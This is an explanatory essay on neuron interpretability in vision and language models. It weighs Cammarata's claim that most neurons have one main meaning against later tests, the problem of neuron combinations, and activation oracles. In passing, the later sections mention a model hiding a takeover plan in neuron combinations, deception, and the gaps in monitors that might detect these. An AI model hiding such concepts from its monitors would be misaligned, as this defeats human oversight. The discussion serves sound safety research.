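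The V-shape explanation covers flames as well as cats and cars, although flames have nothing to do with either, and it predicts what should push the neuron in the opposite direction. This makes it better than an explanation that only links cats and cars, because with enough ingenuity one can find something in common between almost any two pictures.

The 2020 paper also showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and this became standard evidence for superposition. Cammarata now thinks these neurons detect pose. A Chinese news report on the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), describes them as responding to symmetrical objects that face the camera. The training photographs contained far more dogs than cars, so the images researchers generated to activate these neurons as strongly as possible showed dogs.

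If networks pack unrelated features into the same neuron when they run out of neurons, a severe shortage should make this obvious. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons were still easy to interpret, but each covered a broader category. For instance, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. The essay reports a similar pattern across a 300-fold range of network sizes, where small networks had a single car neuron and large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

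Even if superposition is rare, neurons may still have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time, each equally often. Each feature predicts its own next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network is certain a quarter of the time and has to choose among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of

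¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If it fires for both A and B, the network always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, whether or not A and B have anything in common.

Cammarata's position allows for some of this. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's long commentary on the essay, quotes a passage in which Cammarata proposes thinking of a neuron with two or three meanings as one whose meanings the network groups together because it treats them as similar.

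### Ninety percent of poles

For language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about nine in ten poles mainly do one thing, though many also have minor related uses. About 7% do two related things, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The model has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained share is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

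These percentages change when one includes weaker activations. One neuron fired strongly on the Titanic, but also weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it only used earlier text. Another neuron, in a frontier model, fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and Bengali text that contained "pr" words when decoded or translated.

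The rise from 1.7% to 90% compares different models and different standards. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison: Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but the change in standard matters more. The 2023 explanations had to account for most of the variation in a neuron's activations, while the 2026 ones only had to identify a main meaning.

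### Whether a growing neuron forms a new feature

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings during training that are related to those it already has. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

In the last step, training created at least a new link between existing features. "Do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so no weighting of features within a letter detector would make the neuron fire on it. The neuron's input vectors must have turned towards something else that earlier layers already provided for the phrase.

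Whether it also created a new feature depends on how later layers use the neuron's output. They receive a·v from this neuron, which does not identify the text that caused it. If v still has the effect it had when the neuron detected only "iy", the old feature has become broader. If later layers have started to use the signal to predict words about home repair, the neuron would have a new feature, because it now represents a property it did not represent before, roughly "this is about DIY", and the network uses that property as a unit.

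The published example describes only what the neuron responds to, so it doesn't show whether the neuron gained a new feature or its existing feature broadened. A researcher could test this by forcing the neuron to fire at a fixed strength at each training checkpoint and recording how the model's predictions change. If the effect stays the same while the neuron comes to respond to a wider range of inputs, the feature has only broadened.

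The network can also learn to distinguish more things without any neuron becoming more specific. Suppose one neuron fires on "iy" and "do it yourself", and another fires on "do it yourself" and "plumbing". When both fire, the text is probably about DIY, although neither neuron alone shows this.

So the list of neurons stays the same length while its labels go out of date. Updating them is easier than updating an SAE's dictionary because each neuron keeps its place, and Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning mostly reuses what neurons already do. But the number of neurons is a poor guide to how many properties the network represents, or whether it has come to represent more.

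### Predicting and removing neurons

A label that fits the examples someone has already looked at may not predict anything else. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's more technical follow-up, tested whether labels are predictive, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons.

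When researchers set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero each time the model processed a text, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations, which were also the easiest to describe. For most purposes, it may therefore be reasonable to ignore the weak activations that make neurons hard to describe. An auditor might still care about them, because a small average increase in loss can hide a large effect on rare text.

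For each neuron, they then traced which earlier parts of the network made it fire and how later parts used its output. They grouped firings that worked in the same way into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, with several unrelated meanings. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

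AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand and the model is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it will wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one on which the neuron fires.

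A harder test was to remove a neuron and substitute the activations that the other model predicted, token by token, from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only fitted the known examples would probably not make this possible.

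Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, started from a behaviour instead of a neuron. They looked for the smallest set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that could choose between verbs such as "has" and "have" after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". To test a set, they held everything outside it at its average activation and measured the model's remaining preference m for the right verb. The score is

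(m_set − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the preference when all the neurons are at their averages. A set that does the whole job scores 1. The reverse test holds the set itself at its averages, and the preference should then nearly vanish. About 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests, counting a neuron separately for each token position, so neurons were about as economical as SAE latents.

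Arora and colleagues needed sets about 100 times as large when they used the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output instead of its neurons. Each output number is a sum over all the layer's neurons, and nothing in the architecture gives it a meaning of its own, whereas the SiLU gate acts on each neuron separately. Earlier comparisons used the outputs, which made neurons look worse than they are.

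These circuits need few neurons, but each neuron may still have more than one meaning. A neuron could help choose between "has" and "have" in this task and do something unrelated when the model processes a recipe. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. A small group of neurons seemed to handle the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

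Shone and Dunlap tested the meanings of neurons' outputs more directly. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The 1% figure is compatible with Cammarata's estimate that about 10% of poles have two jobs or no known explanation, because the two measure different things. The 1% figure counts concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time. The "John" neuron has unrelated inputs but contributes only one concept, and a neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative presumably wouldn't count toward the 1% either.

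In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by their descriptions usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches. The neurons steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. So neurons are useful even if the disagreement about their meanings is never resolved.

### How loose "one meaning" can be

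Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, and he doesn't think the work significantly changes the big picture.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates a stricter standard with a neuron for the word "blue". The neuron should be strongly active on that word and close to zero otherwise, and changing it should shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. A neuron with one main function and several related ones would not meet this standard. Cammarata also describes a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase turns out to work better than an expensive one. It isn't clear whether that is one concept or a combination of bargains, comparisons and self-satisfaction.

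Cammarata replies that little depends on the exact percentage, and that why things share a neuron matters more. This is a good answer for someone trying to understand a particular neuron, but less so for someone who wants a complete list. If the labeller can make "one thing" as broad as they like, every neuron will get an entry, and some entries will be too vague to rule anything out. The tests by Tigges and colleagues are the better reply, because a vague description should predict poorly.

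Every label also depends on the texts the researchers examined. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recommends testing on gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. If a neuron has a mode that appears once in 100 billion tokens, a sample of 10 billion has about a 10% chance of including it. Writing text to strongly activate the neuron doesn't help much if the text is based on a description that omits the rare mode.

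### Why listing every neuron does not list every concept

Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. In an example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.

A toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview of the field, has three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be 1 for a neuron that fires and 0 for one that doesn't. A later neuron could compute

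ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

which is 1 for a cat and 0 for the other two. The concept "cat" would then have a neuron of its own after all. But the network may not need one. The readout that turns the final activations into predictions can score the word "cat" by

n₁ + n₂ − n₃

which is 2 for a cat and 0 for a chair or bread. The network would name cats correctly, and a complete list of its three neurons would have no entry for them.

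The objection is therefore weaker when the network builds further concepts on a combination, because it may then have a later neuron for that combination. It is stronger when only the readout or the attention heads use the combination. Attention heads are a separate difficulty because they are not neurons, so a list of neurons omits them. The grids of words that form within a prompt, for example, seem to depend largely on attention heads.

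Some evidence suggests that real models rely on combinations of neurons. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) measured how much each neuron in one layer contributes to patterns for a text's topic, its language, and its "archetype", a general pattern such as a tipping point. Few neurons belonged mainly to one of the three, and archetypes differed from topics in which neurons were active. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a reader can interpret them individually, but no single neuron represents the fact itself.

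The latents of an SAE can combine in the same way. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined the overlap between two latents, the text on which both fire. One overlap consisted of farming terms, but the single latent the method matched to it fired on everyday German, French, Spanish and Portuguese nouns. The study concludes that overlaps can express concepts that no single latent does, but warns against treating the difference between two latents as a feature.

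Cammarata doesn't expect to find a neuron for every important concept, and thinks that deception probably consists of many finer parts and that researchers should map the whole network before they try to measure deception. Each neuron they understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, so the work should get easier as they go. Tigges and colleagues similarly describe neurons by their roles in circuits, and include two case studies of how a model distinguishes between the different meanings of one neuron.

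These replies make the combination problem look more manageable, but accepting them means giving up the idea that the list is complete by construction. A list of neurons has zero reconstruction error, as does the SAE that merely copies the neurons, but neither guarantees coverage. An auditor would still have to work out what the neurons can do together. Arora and colleagues show that this is feasible for a behaviour someone has already chosen to study, but nobody has a list of all the behaviours to study.

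### Describing activations in words

A researcher can also have a model describe activations in words, without using a fixed list. The J-lens does this only partly, because it scores single tokens and so is still limited to a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues also describe the concepts it finds as a privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. Sentences can combine words in endless ways, so the answers can describe concepts that nobody prepared an entry for, such as "flattering the user to avoid a question". An auditor can also ask open-ended questions, such as whether the other model is hiding anything.

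The main problem is that an oracle can make things up. Suppose an activation encodes only "British novelist" and "dystopia". The oracle may answer "George Orwell" because he fits that description. That answer could be correct about the text but wrong about what the activation encodes. A verbal description also has no equivalent of reconstruction error to show that something is missing. One could train another model to reconstruct the activation from the description, but false details would go unnoticed if the reconstruction didn't depend on them.

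Researchers have reason to try such tools despite these errors. But according to Astral Codex Ten, feature dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies, and researchers gave up hoping for a single technique that would explain everything.

A monitor that describes activations in words could report a dangerous concept that nobody had thought to list, but only if the concept appears while the monitor is running. It can't establish beforehand that the concept will never appear, which is what enumerative safety was supposed to do.
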